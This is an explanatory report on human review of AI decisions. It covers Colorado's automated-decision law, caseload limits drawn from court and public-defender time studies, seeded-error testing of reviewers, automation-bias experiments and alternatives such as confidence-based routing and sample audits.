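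The law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the attorney general cannot enforce the current Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, and xAI may decide not to file one. If the 28 days began with the adoption on November 19, they end on December 17. The rules still need a formal opinion from the attorney general and publication, and become final 20 days after that. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 regardless, so companies may for some time have duties that nobody can enforce.

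Even without the order, enforcement would be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the Act, and the department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw complained that the promise is not binding and that the department gave no examples. An employer that honestly underestimated how long its reviewers need would presumably not be the first target.

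### Which decisions the laws reach

General laws on automated decisions cover credit much more consistently than they cover content moderation or the courts.

| Law | Credit screening | Content moderation | Sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, for assessing individuals' creditworthiness | Not on the high-risk list | Yes, for tools that help judges apply the law to the facts |
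| UK rules on automated decisions | Yes, if no person is meaningfully involved | Only if the same is true and the effect on the person is significant | Not where a judge genuinely decides |
| California rules | Yes, if a covered business lets the tool replace human judgement | No | No |
| Colorado Act | Yes, if the output materially influences the decision | No | No |

Colorado's gaps come mainly from the Act itself, whose list of covered decisions includes neither the removal of a post nor a criminal sentence. Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) notes that the August draft also explicitly excluded content moderation. In a letter with its October draft, the department stated that the Act does not apply to state and local authorities, though it encouraged them to comply voluntarily. This seems inconsistent with the Act's coverage of essential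 government services and public benefits, and it may leave residents whose benefits depend on a state agency's software with no right to a human review.

Other laws fill some of these gaps. Consumer credit law applies to lenders, the EU's Digital Services Act to online platforms, and the right to due process to American courts. None of the general laws in the table sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload.

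### Knowing in advance what is enough

The main objection to an open standard is that a reviewer can't use it to resist a manager who wants faster reviews. A court or regulator may agree with the reviewer two years later, after someone has lost a flat or a job. The reviewer also can't tell how long a case will take before opening it, because a short file may contain a contradiction that takes half an hour to resolve.

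Defenders of the standard reply that although the law sets no number, the organisation has to decide beforehand how much time is sufficient and write it down. It can't predict the time for a particular file, but it can decide what a reviewer must read, estimate how long that takes on average, and assign work accordingly. If the written estimate is 12 minutes per case, a reviewer with 420 minutes a day can decide 35 cases and can cite the employer's own document to object to a thirty-sixth.

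Colorado's rules encourage this by placing the burden of proof on the company. To rebut the presumption, an employer needs records of what the decision-maker looked at and how much time they had, and the Act requires companies to keep their compliance records for at least three years. Few employers seem ready to keep such records. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, can't recall anyone asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision, because employers measured how quickly recruiters worked instead.

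An employer can put the review time in writing and still set it too low. If it wants two-minute reviews, it can write down that figure and describe a review superficial enough to fit. Outsiders can then at least ask how anyone could read forty pages in two minutes, which they couldn't do if the document only said "sufficient" time. But the employer has chosen both the task and the time, so a reviewer who disagrees with the document still has to argue with the manager.

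Courts and regulators could gradually make the standard more definite by accepting some companies' review times and rejecting others. Colorado may produce few such rulings. Until 2030, if a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must give the company 60 days' notice and a chance to correct it before suing. A company that doubles its review time within those 60 days may end the matter without a ruling on how much time it should have allowed.

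## The case for limits derived from measurement in each domain

Supporters of measurement want employers to base their written review times on evidence about the work. Six minutes per file may be generous at one lender and dangerously short at another, and they argue that nobody can tell which without studying the files and the reviewers.

Organisations have little such evidence for AI outputs so far. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include available time among the organisational factors in their framework for human oversight, but they write that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood". They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a log of review times can't measure by itself.

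### From timed cases to a limit

An organisation first sorts its cases into a few types that need clearly different amounts of attention, using features visible before anyone reviews the file. A lender might separate applicants with one salary and one bank account from self-employed applicants with several accounts.

Competent reviewers then work through a sample of each type, with no speed target, while somebody records the time. Their average time is the case weight. The reviewers need instructions on what to read and check, because without them people review in quite different ways. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found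 this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as focusing on borderline grades or looking for the system's weaknesses. An organisation that timed them without first agreeing on an approach would have averaged the times for several different tasks.

To find out whether reviewers have enough time, the organisation mixes seeded errors into their ordinary work. These are cases for which it knows the right answer but has supplied a wrong AI output. The errors have to resemble the ones the system really makes. If a scoring model sometimes counts a repaid loan as outstanding, a lender learns little by planting misspelt names. The organisation also needs to include cases in which it knows the output is correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every seeded error. The software must stop decisions on invented cases from reaching a customer.

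The organisation can now plot the share of errors caught against the time per case and against how far the reviewer is into the shift. Naito suggests similarly plotting daily workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals, separately for each type of task. The organisation then keeps the workload cautiously below the point at which errors begin to increase, and occasionally seeds errors to check whether detection has got worse.

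Ordinary records can be misleading. Reviewers take longer over hard cases and probably miss more errors in them, so extra time may appear to make people less accurate. If reviewers leave the hard cases until the afternoon, fatigue will seem to reduce their accuracy even though the harder cases caused the drop. The organisation should therefore set the pace itself and shuffle the order of cases during the test.

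The limits depend on a target, such as catching 85% of seeded errors. The minimum review time is the shortest time in which reviewers still meet the target, and the caseload limit is the most cases they can decide in a shift while still meeting it. The minimum should usually be shorter than the case weight. If simple files take eight minutes on average, many good reviews take six, and an eight-minute minimum would make those reviewers wait before they could submit their decisions.

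Measurement can't determine the target miss rate. A lender may find it acceptable to miss 15% of wrongful refusals while its applicants do not, even if both agree on every point in the plot.

When the model or the mix of cases changes, the organisation has to repeat the measurements. A new model may make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to notice. Reviewers who caught 90% of the old model's errors in eight minutes per case may catch a much smaller share of the new model's errors in the same time.

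### What court time studies measure

About 30 American states have used case weights to work out how many judges they need, according to a draft report in the Judicial Council of California's *Data Analytics Advisory Committee Materials for August 20, 2026* (2026). The Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, first approved the method in 2001. For its latest study, more than 650 judicial officers in 17 courts logged their time online for four weeks in August and September 2025. Data from a separate study in Los Angeles brought the total to more than 1,200, over 60% of the state's judicial officers.

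For each type of case, the weight is the average time that judicial officers spend on it, from the first filing to any work that follows the outcome. The number of judges a court needs is then

judges = (cases filed per year × case weight) / (minutes per judge per year)

The draft puts a judge's capacity at 431 minutes of casework a day for 212 days a year, or 91,372 minutes a year. A court would need about 11 judges to handle 10,000 cases a year of a type that takes 100 minutes each.

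Weighting cases by the time they take gives a very different measure of workload from counting them equally. Infractions, which are minor offences such as traffic violations, make up 58.3% of the cases filed in California. Felonies make up less than 4% of filings but 27.5% of the judges' workload. A lender that counts all its AI outputs equally will misjudge its reviewers' workload in the same way if a few files take most of the time.

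A time study records how long people take, which may be less than they need. The Judicial Council of California calls its weights "descriptive averages" and says they are not standards for how long a judge should spend. In a survey accompanying the study, 310 judicial officers rated how adequate their time was. Time for lunch and breaks received the lowest score, 2.95 out of 5. Of those who handled criminal cases, 52% said the cases took more time than they had several years before. The researchers did not use the survey to change the weights.

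If reviewers already rush, a time study will record their rushed pace, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base a limit on it. A time study of Cigna's PxDx reviews would have produced a case weight of 1.2 seconds, if ProPublica's figure is right, which would have described the practice accurately but been useless as a standard. Timing reviewers who have no speed target reduces the problem, but people who have spent years closing files in two minutes may no longer know what else they could check.

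Weights also go out of date. California's previous set came from a time study in 2018. Since then the state has passed laws that create more work after a case ends, and courts hold more hearings remotely. Some of the surveyed judicial officers also mentioned AI-generated filings from people without lawyers. Courts may still be able to use weights that are seven years old, but a lender's supplier may replace its AI model several times in one year. A Council of Europe study of court workload systems found that European courts also have difficulty validating their weights.

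### Washington's limits for public defenders

Asking experts how long the work should take is one way to avoid basing limits on work that is already rushed. The National Public Defense Workload Study of 2023 did this for public defenders, who represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. The research organisation RAND conducted the study with the National Center for State Courts, a committee of the American Bar Association and the lawyer Stephen Hanlon. According to *Defense Standards*, from the Washington State Bar Association (WSBA), participants first reviewed the constitutional and ethical rules, then considered how much time each task requires for the client to receive reasonably effective help.

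The WSBA derived maximum caseloads and case weights from the study, and the Washington Supreme Court adopted the maximums in June 2025. A public defender may take 47 felony credits or 120 misdemeanour credits a year. The old limits were 150 felonies and 300 misdemeanours. A credit is a weighted case, so a county or city can count a demanding case as more than one. The court encourages local weights but does not require them. For a lawyer who works 2,000 hours a year, the time available for an average felony rises from about 13 hours to about 43.

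Expert estimates can be too high. Defence lawyers benefit from lower caseloads and don't pay for the extra colleagues. Someone who estimates a case task by task may also include work that many cases never need. The instruction to assume reasonably effective help, rather than the best possible defence, limits this tendency. But the estimates did not come from comparing client outcomes at different caseloads.

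The effect of review time on errors caught is far easier to measure for people who check AI outputs than for lawyers. A lender can add invented applicants to a reviewer's queue to test whether the reviewer catches planted errors, which nobody can do with defendants in a lawyer's caseload. Suppose a time study gives eight minutes for a type of file and an expert panel recommends 20. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors at eight minutes, 88% at 14 and 89% at 20, the lender has good reason to reject both figures and allow about 14 minutes.

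*Unfunded Mandate Threatens to Decimate Public Safety and Local Budgets*, from the Washington State Association of Counties (WSAC), predicted that the order setting the new limits would devastate county finances without significant state support. The Daily Herald's *Washington's Supreme Court slashes public defender caseload limits* reported that Washington's counties also said there were too few lawyers to meet the limits.

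The bar had proposed phasing in the limits over three years. The court allowed up to ten, starting on January 1, 2026, and required counties and cities to close at least 10% of the original gap each year. The Washington Supreme Court's *Clarifying Order* (2025) puts the minimum yearly cut at 10.3 felony credits and 18 misdemeanour credits. A county that makes only the minimum cuts will still allow 98.5 felony credits after the fifth cut, more than twice the final limit. A county may not let caseloads rise again, even if it is ahead of schedule.

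A lender that discovers it has too few reviewers may also need a transition period. Until it hires more, its reviewers will work faster than its own evidence shows they should. It would make sense to give the proper time first to cases where a missed error does the most harm.

In Washington, King County's Department of Public Defense also reached a binding caseload limit before it ran out of cases. The department represents people whom a hospital or agency wants to commit for psychiatric treatment against their will. Under the standard then in force, a lawyer could take 250 such cases a year, or about 20.8 a month. In the year to June 2024, the department received roughly 4,901, enough for more than 19 full-time lawyers. It had 14, plus two supervisors, and paid three private lawyers to take another 55 cases a month. It had money to hire more people but couldn't find them. On April 25, 2024,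 it told the court that it could accept only five more cases that month, and it reached capacity early again in May and June.

The trial court ordered the department to provide lawyers anyway, and the department did so. On appeal, Justice Mary Yu wrote for the Washington Supreme Court in *In the Matter of the Detention of M.E.* (2026) that the limits are mandatory and that no court may order lawyers to exceed them. But she upheld the orders against the department because they let it decide how to provide the lawyers. The ruling protects each lawyer's time, but the department must still find enough lawyers for everyone. A lender in this position, unlike the department, can change its software so that fewer cases need a reviewer.

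Washington uses another kind of limit for lawyers who represent families. According to the Washington Supreme Court's *WSR 26-02-028* (2026), since July 2026 they may have no more than 45 clients and 60 open cases at any time. A limit on current clients and open cases suits work that continues for months, but a reviewer who finishes each file in one sitting needs a daily limit.

All public defenders in criminal and commitment cases must certify every quarter that they are within the court's limits. The WSBA advises lawyers not to sign if they can't do so truthfully, and tells supervisors not to demand a signature they know would be false. An employer could ask its AI reviewers for a similar statement, but it would be of little use unless reviewers could refuse to sign without risking their jobs.

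### A standard limit with an approved exception

Aviation regulators combine fixed limits with measurement. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets maximum duty periods for passenger airline pilots. For a crew of the minimum size, the maximum ranges from 9 to 14 hours, depending on when the duty starts and how many flights it includes. To exceed these limits, an airline must ask the agency to approve a fatigue risk management system. Under this system, the airline trains its crews, collects their reports of fatigue, monitors how tired they are and evaluates the results. It must show that its arrangement is at least as safe as the standard limits.

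A regulator could treat AI review the same way. A small lender with no data would follow a standard caseload limit for credit files, and a large one could apply for a different limit if it had timed its reviews and tested how well its reviewers detect errors. Evidence like the airport study in which screeners worked for up to 60 minutes without a pause might support such an application.

The weakness of allowing exceptions is that companies apply for them only when they want a looser limit. A lender that tests its reviewers and finds that they need a stricter limit than the standard one could withhold the results. The regulator would have to require companies to report the results of every test they run.

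### A credit queue

Suppose a lender's scoring model refers 400 applications a day to human reviewers. Of these, 70% are simple and take eight minutes to review properly, and 30% are complex and take 25. The average is

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 25 = 13.1 minutes

Each reviewer has 360 minutes a day for casework, enough for 27 average cases. At 27 cases each, the lender needs 15 reviewers.

The lender then adds seeded errors to the cases. Its reviewers catch 90% of them during their first 20 cases of the day and 80% after that. If the target is 85%, each reviewer's limit is 20 cases a day, and the lender needs 20 reviewers instead of 15.

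If the lender promises every applicant the same standard, it has to apply the target to each part of the shift as well as to the daily average. Reviewers who decide all 27 cases catch about 87% of mistakes over the whole day, which is above the target, but the applicant whose file comes twenty-fifth has an 80% chance that the reviewer will notice a mistake.

The five extra reviewers may add less than five salaries to the cost of review. Twenty average cases take 262 minutes, so each reviewer has 98 minutes left for other work, such as answering customers or training colleagues. But 20 reviewers with 20 cases each can handle exactly 400, so the queue will grow whenever somebody is ill.

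Reviewers' workloads can also differ from the average. A reviewer who received 27 complex files would need 675 minutes, nearly twice the working time. The lender can avoid this by assigning work in minutes, counting eight for a simple file and 25 for a complex one, until the total reaches 360.

The limit of 20 is harder to convert into minutes because the test doesn't show why detection fell. If reviewers tire after about 262 minutes of casework, someone with only complex files will reach that point after ten. If the number of decisions tires them instead, 20 may be right for any mix of files. The lender could find out which explanation is right by comparing shifts with different shares of complex files.

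Now suppose the supplier improves the model and the lender allows it to decide 200 of the 280 simple cases without a reviewer.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases for review | 280 | 80 |
| Complex cases for review | 120 | 120 |
| Average minutes per case | 13.1 | 18.2 |
| Total minutes needed | 5,240 | 3,640 |
| Average cases that fit into 360 minutes | 27 | 19 |
| Reviewers needed, from time alone | 15 | 11 |

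The queue has halved, but the work has fallen by only about 30%. If the lender kept expecting 27 cases from each reviewer, it would assign eight people to the queue, and together they would be 760 minutes short every day. Even the stricter limit of 20 cases no longer fits into the working time. The lender also needs a new detection test, because the old one used a different model and an easier mix of cases.

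### How many seeded errors are enough

The lender in the example knew exactly how detection changed after the twentieth case, but a real lender would have to estimate this from a sample, and small samples can be misleading. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors in the first part of the shift and 80% in the second. With 20 seeded errors in each part, they would find 18 and 16 on average, and chance alone could easily produce or hide a difference of two.

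A standard formula gives the approximate number of seeded cases needed in each condition:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is none. n is about 200 for a fall from 90% to 80%, and nearly 700 for a fall from 90% to 85%.

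Fifteen reviewers each decide 27 cases a day, so together they decide 105 cases a day after each reviewer's twentieth. If one case in 20 is seeded, about five of those 105 are seeded, and the lender needs about 40 working days to collect 200 such cases. Reviewing the seeded cases in the whole queue takes about 265 minutes a day, nearly three-quarters of one reviewer's time.

That is manageable for one comparison. But a lender that wanted to test three speeds, two types of case and two parts of the shift would have 12 combinations and need about 2,400 seeded cases. At 20 a day, the test would last 120 working days, and the supplier might replace the model before it ended. The lender could plant errors more often, but reviewers who see more errors may check more carefully than they normally would. Small lenders that use the same model and similar files could combine their results.

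Individual limits are even harder to set. One reviewer would see only about one seeded case every three days in the last part of the shift, so collecting 200 would take more than two years. A lender can use seeded errors to set a common limit and to notice a reviewer who misses very many of them, but not to tell whether a particular reviewer should stop after 18 cases or 22.

The formula for the common limit treats every seeded case as an independent result, but reviewers differ in how many errors they catch. The lender should therefore compare each reviewer's early cases with the same reviewer's late ones. Otherwise, it could mistake the missed errors of a few weak reviewers on long shifts for an effect of the caseload.

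An employer could also use a small sample to claim that a high caseload is safe. Suppose it plants 30 errors in each part of the shift and finds no statistically significant fall in the share that checkers catch. A sample of that size would usually miss a fall from 90% to 80%, so a regulator should ask how large a fall the test could have detected before accepting that there was none.

### When a time becomes a quota

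To calculate case weights, an employer has to record how long each reviewer spends on each case. A manager can use the same records to single out slow reviewers. Suppose four people take six, seven, nine and ten minutes per simple file, so the case weight is the average, eight minutes. The manager tells the two slower reviewers to meet that average, and they do. In the next study, the average is 7.25 minutes. If the manager again tells everyone above the average to meet it, the average in the third study is below seven. The case weight has then fallen by more than a minute, though nobody has checked whether reviewers still catch the errors.

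California's draft report states that its weights are not for evaluating individual judges, but other courts do use weights that way. The Council of Europe found that workload systems designed to evaluate individuals use weighting extensively, while those designed for whole institutions use it as an adjustment.

A rule could forbid employers to use case weights as personal targets, much as the American rule on slides does with its daily maximum. Employers could also show line managers only the average time for each type of case, not individual reviewers' times. A further safeguard would be to lower a case weight only after reviewers have met the detection target at the faster pace. The manager in the example could then still ask for seven-minute reviews, but would first have to pay for a test with several hundred seeded cases.

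Results from seeded errors need similar protection. If reviewers can lose a bonus for missing a seeded error, they will look for signs that a case is invented and warn each other. They may then catch nearly all the seeded errors but miss as many real ones as before.

### Scoring the complexity of a file

Two types of case make for a crude measure, and an organisation with good records might want an estimate for each file. Naito proposes to calculate one from features that software can count, such as the number of claims in a patent application, its length and the number of works it cites. The software divides each count by the median for past applications, and the score is

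S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

where each x is one of these ratios and each w is the weight of that feature. An ordinary application scores 1. If all the weights are 1, an application with twice the usual claims, length and citations scores 8. A count below the median doesn't reduce the score, so a short text can't offset a very large number of claims.

Some evidence supports the individual features. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 applications to the European Patent Office, in which applications with more claims took longer to examine. But nobody has validated a combined score against actual review times in any of the fields Naito considers, which include patents, court filings and academic papers. An institution would have to estimate the weights from its own records and then test whether they predict the time for new cases. If its reviewers had been rushing, the score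 would predict the time for rushed reviews. It would also underestimate the time for short files that turn out to be hard.

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding which jobs a bank should automate. It rates each job on four risks and compares every rating with a threshold of 0.70. The researchers, who work at Santander's AI lab, agreed on the weights among themselves and applied the procedure to simplified job profiles. Three of the four example decisions stayed the same when they raised the thresholds by 14%. That makes the procedure stable, but it doesn't establish that 0.70 was the right threshold.

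An organisation can protect its reviewers without a reliable difficulty score by limiting their review time instead of the number of files they finish. Naito gives the example of an office that caps its examiners' combined review time at 100 hours a week. If a file is harder than its score indicated, it takes up more of the 100 hours, and the office finishes fewer files that week. Applicants at the end of the queue wait longer, but no examiner has to read faster to compensate.

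## The case against relying on time and caseload limits

Limits on time and caseload help only if reviewers with enough time catch a useful share of the errors, which sceptics doubt. A loan officer can read a file for an hour without discovering that one of the debts belongs to another customer, because nothing in the file shows it. Sceptics also object that a formal review step gives the owner of a faulty system someone else to blame.

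### Doctors who could listen as often as they liked

In a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when an AI stops working (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Participants could replay each recording as often as they wanted, and the researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing.

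The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The researchers edited the AI's recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. This second procedure has reduced automation bias in some other experiments.

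Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, they must have followed it in about 42% of those cases.

Having people answer before they saw the AI's recommendation did not help. After seeing it, they got only 52% right in the last block, compared with 65% in the group that saw the recommendation first. They had changed more right answers to wrong ones than the other way round. Their initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but their confidence in those answers fell. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI.

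After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

The trial was small, and the AI failed faster and more completely than most real systems would. The trial shows that people can follow a broken system even when they have all the time they want, but it can't show that extra time makes no difference, because the researchers didn't vary the time available. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue and time pressure to make the task harder in a clinic, which is a reason to keep limits even if they aren't enough.

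Someone who has used a tool for months may be less likely to notice its faults. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes research in which people relied more and more on tools that gave them direct answers. This reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious mistakes when the tools later made them. Giving reviewers a few more minutes per case may not undo a habit formed over thousands of correct answers.

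### What oversight policies take for granted

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that lawmakers require human oversight without checking whether people can provide it. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals from around the world and sorted them by what they require of the human reviewer.

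| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | An agency can comply by having someone sign off the output |
| Stress that a person can override the machine | 14 | People often override the wrong outputs |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | None defines it, and the conditions they suggest rarely improve decisions or are very hard to meet |

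One of those conditions is that reviewers understand how the system reached its output. But explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment less often.

Green also points to a contradiction that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An organisation adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

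According to Green, policies that rely on people to check AI outputs do harm because they make a flawed system look safe enough to use. Even a perfect reviewer would not fix a system whose purpose is unjust. Someone who opposes police facial recognition because it expands surveillance will not be reassured to hear that an officer carefully confirms each match.

Green's evidence is a good reason not to assume that oversight works, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors, and he accepts that better procedures could improve oversight. Most of the research he discusses is about whether people judge algorithms well, and doesn't compare short reviews with long ones.

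### Who gets the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person operating an automated system often absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, and the readings available to the operators were misleading. News reports nevertheless blamed human error.

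Green gives a more recent example from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined, though he had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that nurses could similarly be blamed for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous advice.

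Experiments suggest that the public may accept this. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about 1,800 people to imagine a bank's lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. On a 100-point scale, participants held the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the employee's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. The result held even when they imagined being the employee themselves. Participants saw the AI as less free to act on its own, which partly explained the difference.

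The experiments compared the employee with a teammate, so they don't show that the bank avoids blame. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a plan for a study of AI in surgery, cites surveys in which the public mostly held doctors responsible for harm in AI-assisted care. But it cites other research in which institutions received more blame when an AI was involved.

Fear of blame can also push reviewers towards agreeing with the machine. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, had 2,808 people in the United States and Germany judge a fictional doctor whose cancer patient came to harm. Some read that the doctor gave an unusual dose on the AI's recommendation, and others that the doctor gave it against the AI's advice to use the standard dose. American laypeople rated the first decision 5.16 out of 7 for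 reasonableness and the second 4.74. German doctors also rated the first higher, while German laypeople rated the two about the same. A reviewer who worries about being sued therefore has some reason to follow the AI, however much time they have.

Time records can help either side in a dispute about blame. If the log shows that a reviewer had a file open for six minutes, the employer can ask why they missed the error. If it shows that the employer assigned 500 files that day, the reviewer has a good defence. If nine out of ten colleagues miss the same kind of error in six minutes when the employer tests them with seeded errors, the fault probably lies with the system or the time allowed.

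European law doesn't settle who should answer for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act makes the builder responsible for enabling reviewers to stay aware of the bias, while the bias arises at the organisation using the system. The bias is also hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody can say for certain what the right outcome was.

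### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Sceptics would rather use reviewers where they can do the most good. One method relies on the score that many systems attach to each case, such as the probability that a transaction is fraudulent. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, set out a rule with a lower and an upper threshold:

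- If the score is below the lower threshold, the system decides "no".
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, it decides "yes".
- If the score is in between, a person decides.

The organisation first sets how many cases its staff can review, then chooses the thresholds that give the best results within that budget. If *p* is the score, the average number of errors that one review prevents is

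min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

Suppose that a system's confidence scores are accurate, that it would choose the likelier answer without review, and that reviewers never make mistakes. At a score of 0.5, the system is wrong half the time, so preventing one error takes two reviews on average, or 20 minutes if each review lasts ten minutes. At 0.95 it takes 20 reviews, or 200 minutes, and at 0.99 it takes 100 reviews, or 1,000 minutes.

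Reviewing more cases brings less benefit once the most uncertain ones have been checked. Muric and Minton measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses true cases or raises false alarms. In a simulation with scores clustered near 0 and 1, the best F1 with 20% of cases reviewed was about 0.93. For a real system that matches records, they estimated an F1 above 0.985 with less than 3% of cases reviewed, and close to 0.99 with less than 5%. Nearly doubling the reviewers' work therefore added at most about 0.005 to F1. They had no correct answers to compare with the real system's output, so these estimates depend on its scores being accurate.

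Routing fails when the system is confidently wrong. If a lender's software reads a monthly salary as an annual one, it may give the applicant a very low creditworthiness score and reject them without anyone seeing the case. A change in the incoming data can make many scores unreliable at once. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software for prostate scans, adds a second route to a human. The software sends uncertain scans for manual review, and staff must also refer a case to a radiologist if the image is poor or the result doesn't seem to fit the scan.

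### Auditing a sample

An organisation can also let the system decide and have people check a random sample afterwards. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes such a proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price. He wants developers to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to spot-check it or audit random samples once it is in use.

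Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, a proper check takes ten minutes, and each auditor has 420 minutes a day for checking. Checking every decision would take about 238 auditors, but checking a daily sample of 200 would take five. If the error rate jumps from 2% to 10%, the sample will contain about 20 errors instead of four, and the auditors can report the increase that day.

The auditors should record their own answers before they see the system's, and someone else should compare the two. In the heart-sound trial, doctors' unassisted answers stayed about as accurate while the AI's accuracy collapsed, so a hospital comparing them with the AI's recommendations would have seen disagreement rise sharply. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect such faults because they can monitor many cases at once.

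However, an audit does little for an individual. If auditors check 200 of every 10,000 decisions, a person the system wrongly refuses has a 2% chance of having their case checked, and the refusal has already taken effect. The EDPS adds that a sample can miss errors concentrated in a small group. It recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system is uncertain.

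### Proving that oversight works, or withdrawing the system

Green proposes that a government agency should have to show that oversight works before it adopts an algorithm for important decisions. The agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. It would then test whether people can oversee the algorithm, starting with laypeople in a laboratory and moving on to the professionals who would use it. It would also need a plan to keep monitoring them afterwards.

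The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's case. Green's model for a city is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology. If the evidence doesn't show that people can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it, the agency could not use it with human reviewers. If an algorithm needs frequent correction, Green would have the agency improve it or stop using it. For decisions that need little discretion, he would let a reliable algorithm decide mostly on its own, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

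The result of such a test depends on what counts as success. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards. People with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least as well as people without it. In the last three blocks of their trial, participants with the AI did better than the AI alone but worse than they would have without it. An agency that used only the first standard could therefore approve a tool that makes its staff perform worse.

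The proposal is also harder to apply outside government, since a private lender has no city council to approve its software.

### The cases that still reach a person

Supporters of limits reply that people still need time for the work that all these alternatives leave them. Human review is also unlikely to disappear soon. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve medical AI outputs. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for effective oversight: time to assess the outputs, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. On this view, time is necessary even though the heart-sound trial shows that it isn't sufficient.

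Routing increases the average time reviewers need per case, as in the earlier credit example, because the system handles the easy cases. A lender that introduces routing has to lower its caseload limit accordingly.

The thresholds themselves also depend on review time. If reviewers are wrong in a share *e* of cases, whatever the score, one review prevents on average

min(*p*, 1 − *p*) − *e*

errors. A negative result means that review adds errors. Suppose reviewers are wrong in 20% of cases when they have two minutes and in 5% when they have ten. With two minutes, they improve decisions only for scores between 0.2 and 0.8. With ten, they do so for scores between 0.05 and 0.95. The lender therefore can't set its thresholds sensibly until it has decided how long a review will last.

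Audits need enough time too. If the true error rate is 4% and hurried auditors miss half of the errors, they will tell the organisation that the rate is 2%. If the organisation withdraws the system, people will have to decide every case themselves, which may take longer than checking an output.

Green's test would itself have to specify a review time. If a council approves a tool because caseworkers caught 85% of its errors with ten minutes per case, it has no evidence about how many they would catch in two minutes. A caseload limit could keep the council's reviews close to the pace used in the test.

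## Does more time per case make the review better?

Supporters of limits expect reviewers with more time to catch more errors. Sceptics can point to the heart-sound trial, in which doctors with no time limit still followed a failing AI. The two sides often mean different things by "time". An employer sets the time available for each case through the workload, while a timer sets the minimum time before the reviewer can decide. Reviewers choose how much of that time they spend examining the evidence.

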